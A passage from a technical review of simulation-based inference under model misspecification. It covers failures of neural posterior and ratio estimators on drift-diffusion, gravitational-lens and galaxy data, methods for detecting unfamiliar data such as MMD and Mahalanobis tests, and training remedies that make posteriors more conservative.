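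A two-member ensemble shows how this can happen. Suppose one member returns the exact posterior and the other returns a narrow spike somewhere else. The ensemble's 50% region then consists of the spike alone and contains none of the exact posterior's mass, while the members' own 50% regions contain an average of 25%. But the ensemble's 95% region contains 90% of the exact posterior's mass, compared with an average of 47.5% for the members' own 95% regions.

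A rough calculation shows why ABC was conservative on the Gaussian problem. It assumes that ABC ranks simulations by their Euclidean distance from the two observed summaries. With undistorted data from the middle of the prior, the ABC posterior has a width of about 0.11, close to the exact 0.10. At noise scale 2, no simulation comes near the observed standard deviation of 2.24. Chance variation in the simulated standard deviations then has a large effect on the ranking, so ABC accepts looser matches on the mean, and its posterior widens to about 0.23. ABC may not be conservative on other models. Its coverage was poor on the volatility model, which Cannon and colleagues attribute to bias.

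The benchmark used simple distortions and no summary networks, so it does not cover the large raw data sets on which NPE is often used. The problem it identified remains, and *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues, 2026) cites it when warning that standard methods "may fail sharply out of distribution" if the model is wrong. Gloeckler and colleagues' method compares many candidate simulators because they consider a well-chosen model necessary for reliable amortised inference.

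### Reaction times with a few bad responses

Schmitt and colleagues tested NPE with a summary network on the drift-diffusion model from cognitive psychology, in which a person choosing between two answers accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The five parameters are a drift rate and a threshold for each of two experimental conditions, plus a delay for everything except the decision itself. The summary network compressed each set of reaction times to 10 numbers.

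The likelihood of this model can be computed, so Schmitt and colleagues could run MCMC on the same data as a reference. They generated 100 clean data sets and 100 for each of three kinds of contamination. In the contaminated sets, 10% of the responses were fast guesses, very slow responses caused by mind wandering, or both. They took 4,000 samples from each posterior and used the MMD to measure how much the NPE and MCMC posteriors differed.

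| Data | Median posterior error (95% interval) | MMD between summaries and clean simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.56) | 0.45 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 (1.44 to 3.40) | 2.68 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 (0.23 to 1.01) | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow | 1.90 (0.83 to 3.18) | 2.33 |

Fast guesses increased the median error more than tenfold. Slow responses only doubled it, and many of the data sets containing them had errors within the range for clean data. Schmitt and colleagues use the distance between a data set's summaries and those of clean simulations as a warning signal. Like the error, this distance was smallest for clean data, larger with slow responses, and largest with fast guesses.

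Both methods used the same wrong model, so the comparison isolates the network's error, but it does not show whether the neural posterior was too narrow, too wide or in the wrong place. The MCMC posterior is also not necessarily a better description of the person. In the drift-diffusion model, no response can be faster than the non-decision delay, so a single very fast guess restricts the exact posterior to short delays. The error for fast guesses may be large partly because the exact posterior shifts a long way and the neural posterior does not shift with it.

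In a simpler experiment, Schmitt and colleagues estimated the two means of a two-dimensional Gaussian. When they changed the spread of the data or mixed in noise, a network with two learned summaries, the minimum for the task, was hardly affected, but one with four made larger errors. This fits the results on the toy problem, where an unnecessary summary was enough to make the estimators give wrong results. A wrong prior also led to errors, even when the simulator was correct.

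They found large errors on images too. They trained a network to infer 20 style features of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, then gave it digits from 5 to 9. The root-mean-square error rose from 0.11 to between 0.75 and 0.99. When they repeated the experiment with the digit's label as an extra input, the errors were larger for four of the five new digits.

### A wrong model that NPE handled well

The time-series example of Kelly and colleagues shows that a badly wrong model doesn't always lead to a bad neural posterior. They fitted the one-parameter moving-average model, whose random shocks have variance 1, to 100 points from a stochastic volatility process. That process's log variance fluctuates around −7.6, so the observed series is almost flat. The prior on $\theta$ was uniform between −1 and 1, and the sensible answer, as explained earlier, is $\theta = 0$.

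NPE came close to this value, and so did ABC as Kelly and colleagues lowered the tolerance, but NLE ended up at the edge of the parameter range. Kelly and colleagues also tested Bayesian synthetic likelihood, an older method that treats the summaries as Gaussian. Its posterior had several peaks away from zero because the method, like NLE, measures the mismatch relative to the spread of the simulated summaries.

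NPE probably did well because extrapolating the trends in its training data led to roughly the right answer. In the simulations, the variance and autocovariance both shrink as $\theta$ approaches zero, so a network that extrapolates these trends to an even smaller variance estimates a $\theta$ near zero. In the Gaussian toy problem, by contrast, the unfamiliar summary is unrelated to the parameter, so extrapolating any trend in it introduces error.

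One data set isn't enough to show that NPE is safer than NLE, and both failed on the toy problem, so it is hard to choose between them in advance. ABC is easier to analyse, but Kelly and colleagues note that its intervals generally don't have the stated coverage when the model is wrong, and that a popular regression adjustment can move its posterior away from the pseudo-true value.

### Small changes chosen to mislead the network

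The distortions so far were large or affected many observations. Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, asked how much damage a small change could do if someone chose it to be as harmful as possible. For a data set $x$, they searched for the perturbation $\delta$ that moves the neural posterior furthest while staying below a size limit $\epsilon$:

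$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\; \mathrm{KL}\big[q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\,\|\,q_\phi(\theta \mid x+\delta)\big].$$

Researchers trained neural posterior estimation (NPE) on 100,000 simulations for each of six benchmark problems and a linear Gaussian model, then attacked 10,000 held-out data sets per problem with targeted changes. As a control, they added random noise of the same size. On every problem except the linear Gaussian one, the targeted changes shifted the posterior several orders of magnitude more than the random noise did, measured by KL divergence. Stronger attacks produced overconfident posteriors around wrong parameter values.

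A small change in the data would normally change the exact posterior only a little. On some of the problems, Gloeckler and colleagues compared the network's posterior with MCMC and confirmed that the network approximated the exact posterior poorly on the perturbed data. In the examples they plotted, simulations using parameters drawn from the network's posterior matched neither the original nor the perturbed data.

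The failures were mostly due to the particular network, since attacks on different density estimators for the same simulator differed widely. The simulator also contributed in at least one case. In the attacked epidemic data, infections rose again after nearly reaching zero, which the epidemic model cannot produce.

The attacks also worked on a realistic neuroscience model with 31 parameters. It simulates three neurons in the crab's pyloric network, a small circuit in the stomach's nervous system. Gloeckler and colleagues trained on about 750,000 simulations, each with three voltage traces of 800 points. A small perturbation produced a very different posterior, and simulations from that posterior no longer resembled the recording.

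Ensembles barely helped against these attacks, and neither did adding noise to the training data. A penalty on the network's sensitivity worked better. For a small perturbation,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\,\|\,q_\phi(\theta \mid x+\delta)\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} \mathcal{I}_x\,\delta,$$

where the Fisher information matrix $\mathcal{I}_x$ measures how fast the log posterior density changes with the data. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix gives the worst-case direction. Gloeckler and colleagues penalised the sum of the eigenvalues, which is cheaper to compute and never smaller than the largest one. The attacked posteriors then often became too wide instead of too narrow and still covered the true parameters. Training took four times as long, and the penalty costs some accuracy on clean data.

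These results describe a worst case, because real data don't come from an adversary. The random perturbations, which are closer to ordinary measurement error, did much less harm. But later work on gravitational lenses found that barely visible changes can cause serious errors even when nobody has optimised them against the network.

### Gravitational lenses

In strong gravitational lensing, a massive galaxy bends the light of a more distant one into arcs or a ring. Small clumps of dark matter in the nearer galaxy, called subhalos, distort these arcs slightly. *Robustness of Neural Ratio and Posterior Estimators to Distributional Shifts* (Filipp, Hezaveh and Perreault-Levasseur, 2024) estimated subhalo abundance from simulated images and changed one feature of the test images at a time.

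A neural ratio estimator (NRE) trained on simulated images of gravitational lenses recovered the true values from images like those in training, even with 500 lenses combined. All the training lenses had a mass profile with a slope of exactly 2. When the test slopes varied around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 1%, the true values fell outside the 3-sigma region with only 50 lenses. Increasing the noise by 1% of the sky brightness also caused a significant bias. Of the changes to the background galaxies, replacing the artificial ones with images of real galaxies caused the strongest bias. Some changes that noticeably altered the images, such as changing the size of the background galaxies, caused relatively little bias.

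Combining many lenses makes such errors more serious. Suppose each lens gives a Gaussian posterior of width $w$ with the same bias $b$. For $N$ lenses, the combined width is $w/\sqrt{N}$ but the bias remains, so

$$\frac{\text{bias}}{\text{reported width}} = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{b}{w}.$$

With 50 lenses, a bias of 0.42 widths per lens is enough to put the true value 3 reported widths from the combined estimate. With 500 lenses, a bias of 0.13 widths is enough. The posterior for a single lens could therefore look almost right while the combined result rules out the true value.

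Filipp and colleagues also calibrated their ratio estimator after training, but this did not protect it against these shifts. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (Jarugula, Nord and colleagues, 2026) still describes overconfidence as typical of neural density estimation and adds its own coverage correction, tested on simulated lenses.

For sequential NPE, Filipp and colleagues used ten simulated lenses per test. They added 30 to 50 blobs of light, each at least ten times dimmer than the galaxy, to the background galaxies. The difference was barely visible, but the truth fell outside the 2-sigma region. A large shift in the Einstein radius, which sets the size of the ring, caused no bias. Their analysis included a step that estimates the population's distribution of lens properties and corrects for a wrong prior. This correction works for a few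 well-understood parameters, but the appearance of background galaxies has too many dimensions to correct in the same way.

Swierc, Tamargo-Arizmendi and colleagues (2024) tested domain-adaptive training, one proposed remedy, in *Domain-Adaptive Neural Posterior Estimation for Strong Gravitational Lens Analysis*. For comparison, they trained an ordinary NPE network on 200,000 almost noiseless images and applied it to images with noise like that of the Dark Energy Survey. The ordinary network's average error in the Einstein radius was 0.26 arcseconds, compared with typical uncertainties of about 0.01 arcseconds for traditional methods, and its posteriors were highly overconfident. The test was severe because astronomers would normally put realistic noise into the training images, so it shows the error from leaving out a known effect more than the error to expect from a careful simulation.

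A difference between training and test data need not reduce accuracy. *Lens Model Accuracy in the Expected LSST Lensed AGN Sample* (2025) studies lenses that the Rubin Observatory's sky survey should find. It compares a realistic test set, whose distribution differed from that of the training set, with a random sample from the training distribution. The estimates scattered more widely around the truth in the random sample, which included uninformative lenses and some from sparsely covered parts of the training range. The realistic set contained only detectable, informative lenses. Accuracy depends on where the new data lie and how much information they carry.

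### Real galaxies

The right answer for real observations is usually unknown, but different networks can give conflicting results. In *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025) re-examined an analysis of galaxies from the Baryon Oscillation Spectroscopic Survey (BOSS). The earlier analysis used NPE to infer cosmological parameters such as $\sigma_8$, which describes how unevenly matter is spread through the universe. Its training data were 20,000 simulated galaxy catalogs, each reduced to 3,677 summary statistics.

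The estimates of $\sigma_8$ were biased on catalogs from two alternative simulators, which used different methods to place galaxies or model the growth of structure. Leaving out the smallest scales largely removed the bias. On the real BOSS data, however, networks with similar losses on held-out simulations gave clearly different posteriors. They were all approximating the same exact posterior, so they could not all be accurate, and the held-out loss could not be used to choose among them.

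Pierre and colleagues concluded that the observation probably lay outside the training distribution. To correct for this, they discard summaries that differ between related simulators, then move the observation back into the simulated range. Analyses of the same survey with other summary statistics had not reported such problems, but Pierre and colleagues caution that those analyses may have used weaker tests.

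## Detecting unfamiliar data before trusting the posterior

Pierre and colleagues noticed a problem with their galaxy data because several trained networks gave different answers. Researchers who favor detection want a warning before anyone uses a posterior. They accept that a network trained on simulations won't be reliable for every observation. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) argue that the same network can suit some real data sets perfectly and be useless for others, so users have to check each one. In their workflow, data sets that resemble the simulations get the fast neural posterior, and the rest go to a slower method with stronger guarantees.

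The main advantage is speed. Schmitt and colleagues mention a psychology study that ran amortised inference on more than a million data sets, which would have taken years with MCMC. If the check sends a tenth of the data sets to MCMC, most of that time is still saved. Schmitt and colleagues also suggest that correcting only the flagged data sets may work better than training a network to be more robust everywhere.

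### A test on the learned summaries

Schmitt and colleagues test the summary vector $z = h_\psi(x)$ instead of the raw data. They first add a penalty to the usual NPE loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, x)}\big[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid h_\psi(x))\big] + \gamma\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big[p(h_\psi(x))\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big].$$

The penalty, weighted by $\gamma$, pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard Gaussian distribution, so the familiar region has a simple, known shape. In theory this doesn't reduce accuracy, because a network can reshape the distribution of its summaries without losing information. In practice it can make training harder, although the posteriors on familiar data stayed accurate in the paper's experiments.

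For simulated summaries $z, z'$ and observed summaries $z^o, z^{o\prime}$, the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(z, z')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(z^o, z^{o\prime})] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z, z^o)],$$

where the kernel $\kappa$ is a measure of similarity that falls with distance. Schmitt and colleagues use a sum of Gaussian kernels of different widths. If the two groups have the same distribution, summaries from different groups are as similar as summaries from the same group, and the MMD is zero.

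After training, the test has four steps:

1. Simulate a large number of new data sets and compute their summaries.
2. Compute the summaries of the $N$ observed data sets and their MMD from the simulated ones.
3. Repeat step 2 many times with $N$ simulated data sets in place of the observed ones. This shows how much the MMD varies when the model is right.
4. Choose a false-alarm rate $\alpha$, such as 5%. The critical value is the MMD that only this fraction of the repetitions exceeds. A higher MMD for the observed data raises an alarm.

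The procedure needs no real training data and no guess about how the simulator might be wrong. It also works for a single observation. In that case the first two terms of the MMD don't depend on the observation, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \text{constant} - 2 \times \text{average similarity to the simulations}.$$

The MMD therefore depends only on how densely simulated summaries surround the observed one. It also has an upper limit because the similarity can't fall below zero, so beyond some distance, moving the observation further away no longer changes it.

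### Results on epidemics and tumors

Schmitt and colleagues tested a model of cancer cells and the surrounding stromal cells with four hand-picked summaries, such as the number of cells of each type. A small network turned these summaries into a Gaussian vector. The simulator left out necrosis, the death of cells in the core of a tumor. The MMD rose with the share of cells affected. When each cell had a 75% chance of being affected, the probability that the test would detect the wrong model (its power) was essentially 1.

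Researchers also trained a network on a detailed model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. They simulated time series from three models that each lacked one component, and tested whether these series could be detected as unfamiliar at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Missing component | Power with one series | With two | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government interventions | 0.998 | 0.958 | about 1 |
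| Observation process | 0.789 | 0.804 | about 1 |
| A "carrier" stage of infection | 0.631 | 0.690 | about 1 |

Finally, they tested the reported German data from March 1 to April 21, 2020. The MMD was well below the critical value, and they concluded that the model was well specified for this period. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because Germany supplies only one series, and with one series the test failed 37% of the time to detect that the carrier stage was missing.

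Testing several series at once raises the power, but it can also cause false alarms, because real series often come from similar parameters, whereas the simulated series come from parameters spread over the whole prior. In the experiment, five series from the training model had a median MMD of 1.66, and five from the wrong models had medians of 2.0 to 2.1. Five identical copies of one ordinary series would have the same MMD as that series alone, typically 3.70, because all five lie at the same point. Five regions with nearly the same infection rates could therefore set off the alarm even if the simulator were perfect and the network accurate for each region.

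### How many summaries to use

The number of learned summaries affects both which mismatches can be detected and how large the network's errors are. In the experiment with two Gaussian means, Schmitt and colleagues could detect wrong priors with two learned summaries, but not changes in the variance or noise. With four summaries they detected all three, but the four-summary network also made larger errors when the variance or noise was wrong.

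The extra summaries can capture the spread of the data, which reveals a wrong variance but also gives the density estimator an unfamiliar input. Schmitt and colleagues suggest using many summaries if detection matters most, and few if robustness does. They also suggest that about 40 summaries might be less fragile for the COVID-19 model, where 40 principal components explained 95% of the variance in the network's 192 summaries.

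Kühmichel and colleagues advise BayesFlow users to learn at least two to four times as many summaries as parameters. The four-summary network falls within that range because there are two parameters to infer. Users could avoid the trade-off by giving the density estimator a short vector and running the test on a longer one, since the two need not be the same.

Whichever vector analysts choose, the test cannot detect a mismatch in anything the summaries leave out. Pierre and colleagues point out that an observation can lie outside the simulated data while its summaries lie inside the simulated range. A statistic that separates simulations from observations well is more likely to reveal a fault.

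### Distance from the center of the simulations

Li and colleagues use a simpler score, the Mahalanobis distance. If $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the simulated summaries $s(x)$, it is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(s(x) - \mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s(x) - \mu)}.$$

One test flags an observation if its distance from the center of the training simulations exceeds that of 95% of those simulations. The test takes almost no time to compute, but it treats the familiar region as an ellipsoid, so it does not flag an observation that falls in a gap inside that region. Kühmichel and colleagues note that the Gaussian penalty makes the summaries better suited to this kind of test.

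The test works easily on the toy problem, which uses a mean and a standard deviation as summaries. The cut-off for two Gaussian summaries is about 2.45, and the noisy observations that misled the estimators had standard deviations 6 and 17 units above the simulated average.

A fault that affects only a small part of the vector is harder to detect when the vector is long. Suppose the summaries are exactly Gaussian and a fault shifts one of them. With two summaries, the shift has to be about 2.2 standard deviations to trigger the alarm half the time. With 16 summaries it has to be 3.4, and with 192 it has to be 5.8, because chance variation in the other summaries also adds to the distance. Adding summaries reveals more kinds of faults but makes each one harder to detect.

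### Density as a measure of familiarity

Deistler and colleagues recommend two checks before training an inference network. The quicker one is to plot histograms of the simulated summaries and see whether the observation falls within them, though this can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. The more thorough one is to fit a density estimator, such as a normalising flow, to the simulated data. If the observation has a far lower density than any of the simulated data, the simulator is probably wrong.

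Flows can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar data because they can give it higher density than new data of the kind they were trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects such as dogs and trucks, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the log density of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher on average. A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher density to handwritten digits, and two other types of generative model had the same problem. The effect can depend on which dataset is used for training, since a flow trained on house numbers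 did not give higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs.

A density model can fail to flag unfamiliar data because the highest density need not be where typical data lie. In the time-series example of Kelly and colleagues, the observed series is almost flat, while the simulated series have a variance of at least 1. Even a perfect density model for the simulated series would give the flat one a log density about 50 nats higher than a typical simulation, because each fluctuation in a typical series lowers its density. The Mahalanobis distance on the 100 raw values also fails to flag the flat series, since it is about 0.2 for that series and about 10 for a typical simulation. The two summaries, variance and autocovariance, would flag the flat series, which lies about 3.6 standard deviations from their center.

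A two-sided test that also flags unusually high densities would catch the flat series. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) point out in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that it would miss unfamiliar data whose densities are similar to those of the training data. They attribute the failures largely to the way flows process images. Each layer uses some of the pixels to predict others, and the density is high when these predictions are good. Neighboring pixels have similar colors in nearly all images, so a flow can predict them well even in images unlike any it trained on.

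Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows could separate two image collections if trained explicitly to do so. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because many ways of spreading density outside the training data give the same loss. The architecture determines which one the flow learns, just as it determines how a neural posterior extrapolates. Detection improved when they trained flows on high-level image features instead of pixels. This is a reason to fit the density to summaries, although the summaries may omit whatever distinguishes the data from the simulations.

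### Checks that use the posterior

A posterior predictive check draws parameters from the posterior, runs the simulator with them, and compares the results with the observation. Kelly and colleagues describe it as part of ordinary model building, in which a poor match leads the modeller to revise the prior, the data or the structure of the model. Schmitt and colleagues object to using the check to detect unfamiliar data, because it relies on the posterior that is in doubt.

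This objection applies to the constructed heads for the toy problem, where the observed standard deviation is 2.24 but simulations from any posterior have standard deviations near 1. A check on the standard deviation therefore fails even if the network returns the exact posterior. The failure is evidence against the simulator, but it doesn't show whether the network's posterior is accurate.

The result of a check on the mean depends on the network. For the overconfident head, whose posterior center is off by 0.25, the observed mean lies 2.4 standard deviations from the simulated means, which is enough to raise suspicion. For the head whose posterior is more than three times too wide, it lies only 0.7 standard deviations away, so the check passes. Predictive checks can detect narrow posteriors in the wrong place, but they are poor at detecting posteriors that are too wide.

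*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the predictions of the ordinary Bayesian posterior, which narrows around the pseudo-true parameter, with those of a posterior built to predict well, which stays wide if no single parameter value fits. A large maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the predictions indicates that the model is wrong. Detection was harder with many parameters, and the formal test was practical for the toy models but not for a seismic imaging case study.

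*Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni, 2025) proposes training several networks and measuring the KL divergences between their posteriors. This turns the disagreement that Pierre and colleagues noticed into a routine check. It tests whether to trust the posterior more directly than a test for unfamiliar data does, because it compares the posteriors themselves. But the networks can agree on a wrong answer, for example if their shared architecture makes them extrapolate the same way. A large divergence can also come from too few training simulations.

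Li and colleagues describe two more demanding checks. One tests whether the posteriors for an individual data set stay consistent as more data are added, which requires new simulations for each data set and a network that accepts inputs twice as large. The other trains a classifier to distinguish pairs of data and neural posterior draws from simulated pairs of data and parameters. In theory, this can establish whether the neural posterior is accurate, but the results depend heavily on how well the classifier is trained. The classifier is also trained on simulated data, so it too has to extrapolate when the observation is unfamiliar.

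### Tests for specific faults

A general alarm doesn't tell the user what is wrong. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, add many kinds of distortion to simulated data and train networks to recognise each one. For a distortion $i$, the test statistic is

$$t_i(x) = -2\log\frac{p_{\text{sim}}(x)}{p_{\text{dist}}(x \mid i)},$$

which is large when the distorted simulator explains the data better than the original one. The individual statistics show where a fault lies. Their sum is more sensitive to many small faults spread over the data. For independent Gaussian noise and distortions of single data points, under some further conditions, the sum reduces to the familiar chi-squared test of fit.

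Running many tests produces some small p-values by chance. In one example, Anau Montel and colleagues ran 303 tests on a noisy wave with 100 data points. If those tests were independent, about 60% of data sets from a perfect model would give at least one p-value below 0.003. To correct for this, they simulate many data sets, record the smallest p-value for each, and compare the observed minimum with these values. This also accounts for correlations between the tests.

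The method was applied to GW150914, the first gravitational wave that the LIGO detectors recorded. Tests for distortions of single time steps and of groups of eleven gave overall p-values of a few tenths, so they showed no sign of a fault.

The user must choose the distortions in advance, and a wider choice requires a larger network. Anau Montel and colleagues did not study how the distortions affect the posterior. A significant distortion may not affect the inferred parameters, while one that mimics a change in the parameters may be hard to detect.

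### From the alarm to the fallback

Li and colleagues use a detector to decide which neural posteriors to accept. They first check on simulated data that the network is calibrated and can recover known parameters. If it passes, they compute the Mahalanobis distance of each observed data set and accept the neural posterior for those below the cut-off. For the others, they use importance sampling and, if necessary, MCMC. They tested this workflow on four problems. The first uses data simulated from a prior twice as wide as the training prior, the second uses data from the training model itself, and the last two use real data.

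| Problem | Data sets | Flagged | Expected if every data set came from the training model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values, wider prior | 1,000 | 477 | 50 |
| Binary outcomes, training model | 10,000 | 481 | 500 |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 1,313 | 426 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 1,502 | 750 |

The last column follows from the 5% false-alarm rate. If most of the real data fit the model well, up to a third of the alarms on the mouse data and half of those on the human decision data would be false. Li and colleagues accept this because a false alarm only adds computing time. When accuracy is critical, they advise using importance sampling on every data set, even those that pass the test.

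This reasoning assumes that a fallback exists. Importance sampling and MCMC both need a computable likelihood, which many users of NPE lack. A false alarm would lead these users to doubt a good posterior, while a correct alarm would leave them needing another method or a better simulator.

BayesFlow now includes every stage of the workflow and the MMD test. According to Kühmichel and colleagues, the sbi package can also detect misspecification, but NeuralEstimators.jl cannot.

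### Alarms and actual errors

A detector measures how unusual the data are, not how wrong the posterior is. Li and colleagues compared the two on about 1,000 data sets per problem, using MCMC posteriors as the reference. On the three problems with unfamiliar data, error tended to increase with Mahalanobis distance, and flagged posteriors were clearly worse than accepted ones. But some data sets at small distances had poor posteriors. Varying the false-alarm rate from 1% to 50% had little effect on the typical quality of the accepted posteriors.

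For the binary outcomes, which came from the training model, the correlation was negative. The 481 alarms for these outcomes were harmless because the flagged posteriors were good. The flat time series, which NPE handled well, is another harmless case.

The handwritten-digit experiment shows that the size of the MMD is a poor guide to the size of the error. Besides the unfamiliar digits described earlier, Schmitt and colleagues tested the training digits, 0 to 4, in more extreme writing styles. The table gives root-mean-square errors against the true style features for networks with and without the digit's label as an input.

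| Test images | MMD, no label | Error, no label | MMD, with label | Error, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 4, extreme styles | 1.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 0.86 | 2.58 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 3.49 | 0.97 | 2.25 | 1.22 |
| 7 | 3.79 | 0.99 | 2.03 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 3.87 | 0.84 | 2.39 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 5.70 | 0.75 | 2.47 | 0.69 |

The MMD was higher for every unfamiliar group than for ordinary digits from 0 to 4, so it could flag unfamiliar data, but it did not reliably track the size of the error. Among the new digits without labels, 9 had the highest MMD and the smallest error, while 6 had the lowest MMD and nearly the largest error. With labels, the extreme styles had less than a tenth of the MMD of any new digit but a larger error than the digit 9. Part of that error may come from the narrow training prior rather than the network, because the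 comparison is with the true styles, not the exact posterior.

Small faults are the most likely to cause errors without raising an alarm. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes a method that corrects the summaries only when an MMD test flags the data. In a Gaussian example, performance dropped suddenly at levels of contamination too low to trigger the correction. Checking gravitational lenses one at a time would probably also miss the small biases that become serious when astronomers combine many lenses. Testing all the lenses together has more power, but only if the simulated population matches the real one in other respects.

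A detector can fail across a whole field of application. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors in 264 settings on networks that predict the properties of materials. Its measure is AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, and the best had a mean of 0.531. Mahalanobis distance also stayed close to chance in the harder splits that the benchmark examined separately. AUROC rose with the gap in prediction error between familiar and unfamiliar data, so some of the missed shifts may have been harmless. These networks predict single values and have no summaries shaped for detection, so the figures don't carry over directly to NPE. Users still need to test a detector on realistic faults in their own simulator.

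## Training the estimator to be less confident

Many users who get an alarm have no exact method to fall back on, so some researchers try to make the neural posterior wide enough from the start. They accept some loss of precision because they believe a posterior that is too wide does less scientific harm than one that is too narrow. For example, a wider posterior would leave both cold and warm dark matter possible, while a narrow one that wrongly favored cold dark matter could lead researchers to rule out the sterile neutrino, a candidate for warm dark matter.

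Common measures of accuracy do not distinguish a posterior that is too narrow from one that is too wide. Hermans and colleagues give an example that uses a classifier to distinguish samples of an approximate posterior from samples of the exact one. The classifier's AUROC was 0.7 both when the approximation was too narrow and when it was too wide, so they also judge methods by expected coverage.

### Overconfidence without a simulation gap

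Hermans and colleagues tested seven methods: NPE and NRE, sequential versions of NPE, NRE and NLE, and two forms of ABC. They used seven problems, including particle collisions, a queue, an epidemic on a grid and merging black holes, with training sets of 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each amortised method and training set size, they trained five networks and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. The other methods need a new run for every observation, so they repeated the inference for 300 observations. Testing one of these methods took about 2,800 days of processor time, compared with 200 for an amortised one.

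Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was most common in the non-amortised methods with few simulations, which is the situation they were designed for. Large training sets helped but did not guarantee good coverage. Sequential methods can also compound an error from one round to the next.

All the test data came from the simulator, so the simulation gap did not cause these failures. Researchers designed most of the remedies below for this setting, where the model is right but the training is imperfect.

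### Averaging over networks

Suppose network $m$ in an ensemble of $M$ networks returns a posterior with center $\mu_m$ and width $w_m$. The width of the averaged posterior then follows from

$$w_{\text{ens}}^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} w_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (\mu_m - \bar{\mu})^2,$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average center. The second term adds width when the networks disagree. Hermans and colleagues found that ensembles of five had consistently higher expected coverage than their average member, though some were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations did not always help, possibly because each one then saw fewer distinct simulations.

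Ensembles can also produce posteriors that are too wide. Regier (2026), in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, found this for mixtures of ordinary NPE networks on all three synthetic problems. Averaging the networks makes the posterior's center more accurate, but its width does not shrink to match. In the most extreme case, the reported variance was about five times the average squared error.

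A Bayesian neural network takes the averaging further. It replaces a single set of weights $w$ with a probability distribution over weights, given the training set $D$:

$$q(\theta \mid x) = \int q(\theta \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

With few simulations, many different network weights fit the training set, and averaging their predictions reflects the disagreement between them. The result also depends on the prior over weights. *Conservative Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Deep Learning* (de la Brassinne Bonardeaux, 2024) shows that a common choice, independent Gaussian weights, can give poor coverage even before training. It proposes starting from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, whose average function returns the simulator's prior for every data set. An optimiser then adjusts the prior over weights until networks drawn from it resemble functions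 drawn from the Gaussian process.

The doctoral thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* reports tests of this method. With as few as about ten simulations, the posteriors were conservative or only slightly overconfident. However, the method sometimes needed orders of magnitude more simulations than ordinary NPE to become as informative. Giving the prior over weights less influence reduced the number of simulations needed but brought back some overconfidence. In a cosmology problem with up to 1,800 training simulations, the version with the weakened prior was conservative where a single network was overconfident, and it produced an informative posterior with a few hundred simulations.

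### Penalties during training

Balancing changes the training of the classifier in NRE, which estimates the probability $\hat{d}(\theta, x)$ that a pair is genuine rather than shuffled. A classifier is balanced if

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta, x)}\big[\hat{d}(\theta, x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)p(x)}\big[\hat{d}(\theta, x)\big] = 1.$$

The ideal classifier $d$ meets this condition. To enforce it, the method adds a penalty to the training loss equal to $\lambda$ times the squared difference between the condition's two sides.

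The balancing condition encourages caution. It makes $\big(p(\theta, x) + p(\theta)p(x)\big)\,\hat{d}(\theta, x)$ integrate to one, so this product is a probability density. The KL divergence from $p(\theta, x)$ to this density cannot be negative, and it equals the average of $\log(d/\hat{d})$ over genuine pairs. By Jensen's inequality, the average of $d/\hat{d}$ over genuine pairs is therefore at least 1. In this average sense, a balanced classifier is no more certain about genuine pairs than the ideal classifier is. A matching result holds for shuffled pairs, but neither result rules out overconfidence for a particular data set.

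In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Arnaud Delaunoy reports that balanced NRE with $\lambda = 100$ was conservative on all six test problems, with training sets from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, while ordinary NRE was often overconfident. The balanced posteriors were less informative, but the difference shrank as the training set grew. A very large $\lambda$ can make the network return the prior, as happened on the particle-collision problem with 1,024 simulations at values of about 1,000 or more. A classifier that always outputs 0.5 produces this result and is perfectly balanced. The thesis also extends balancing to NPE.

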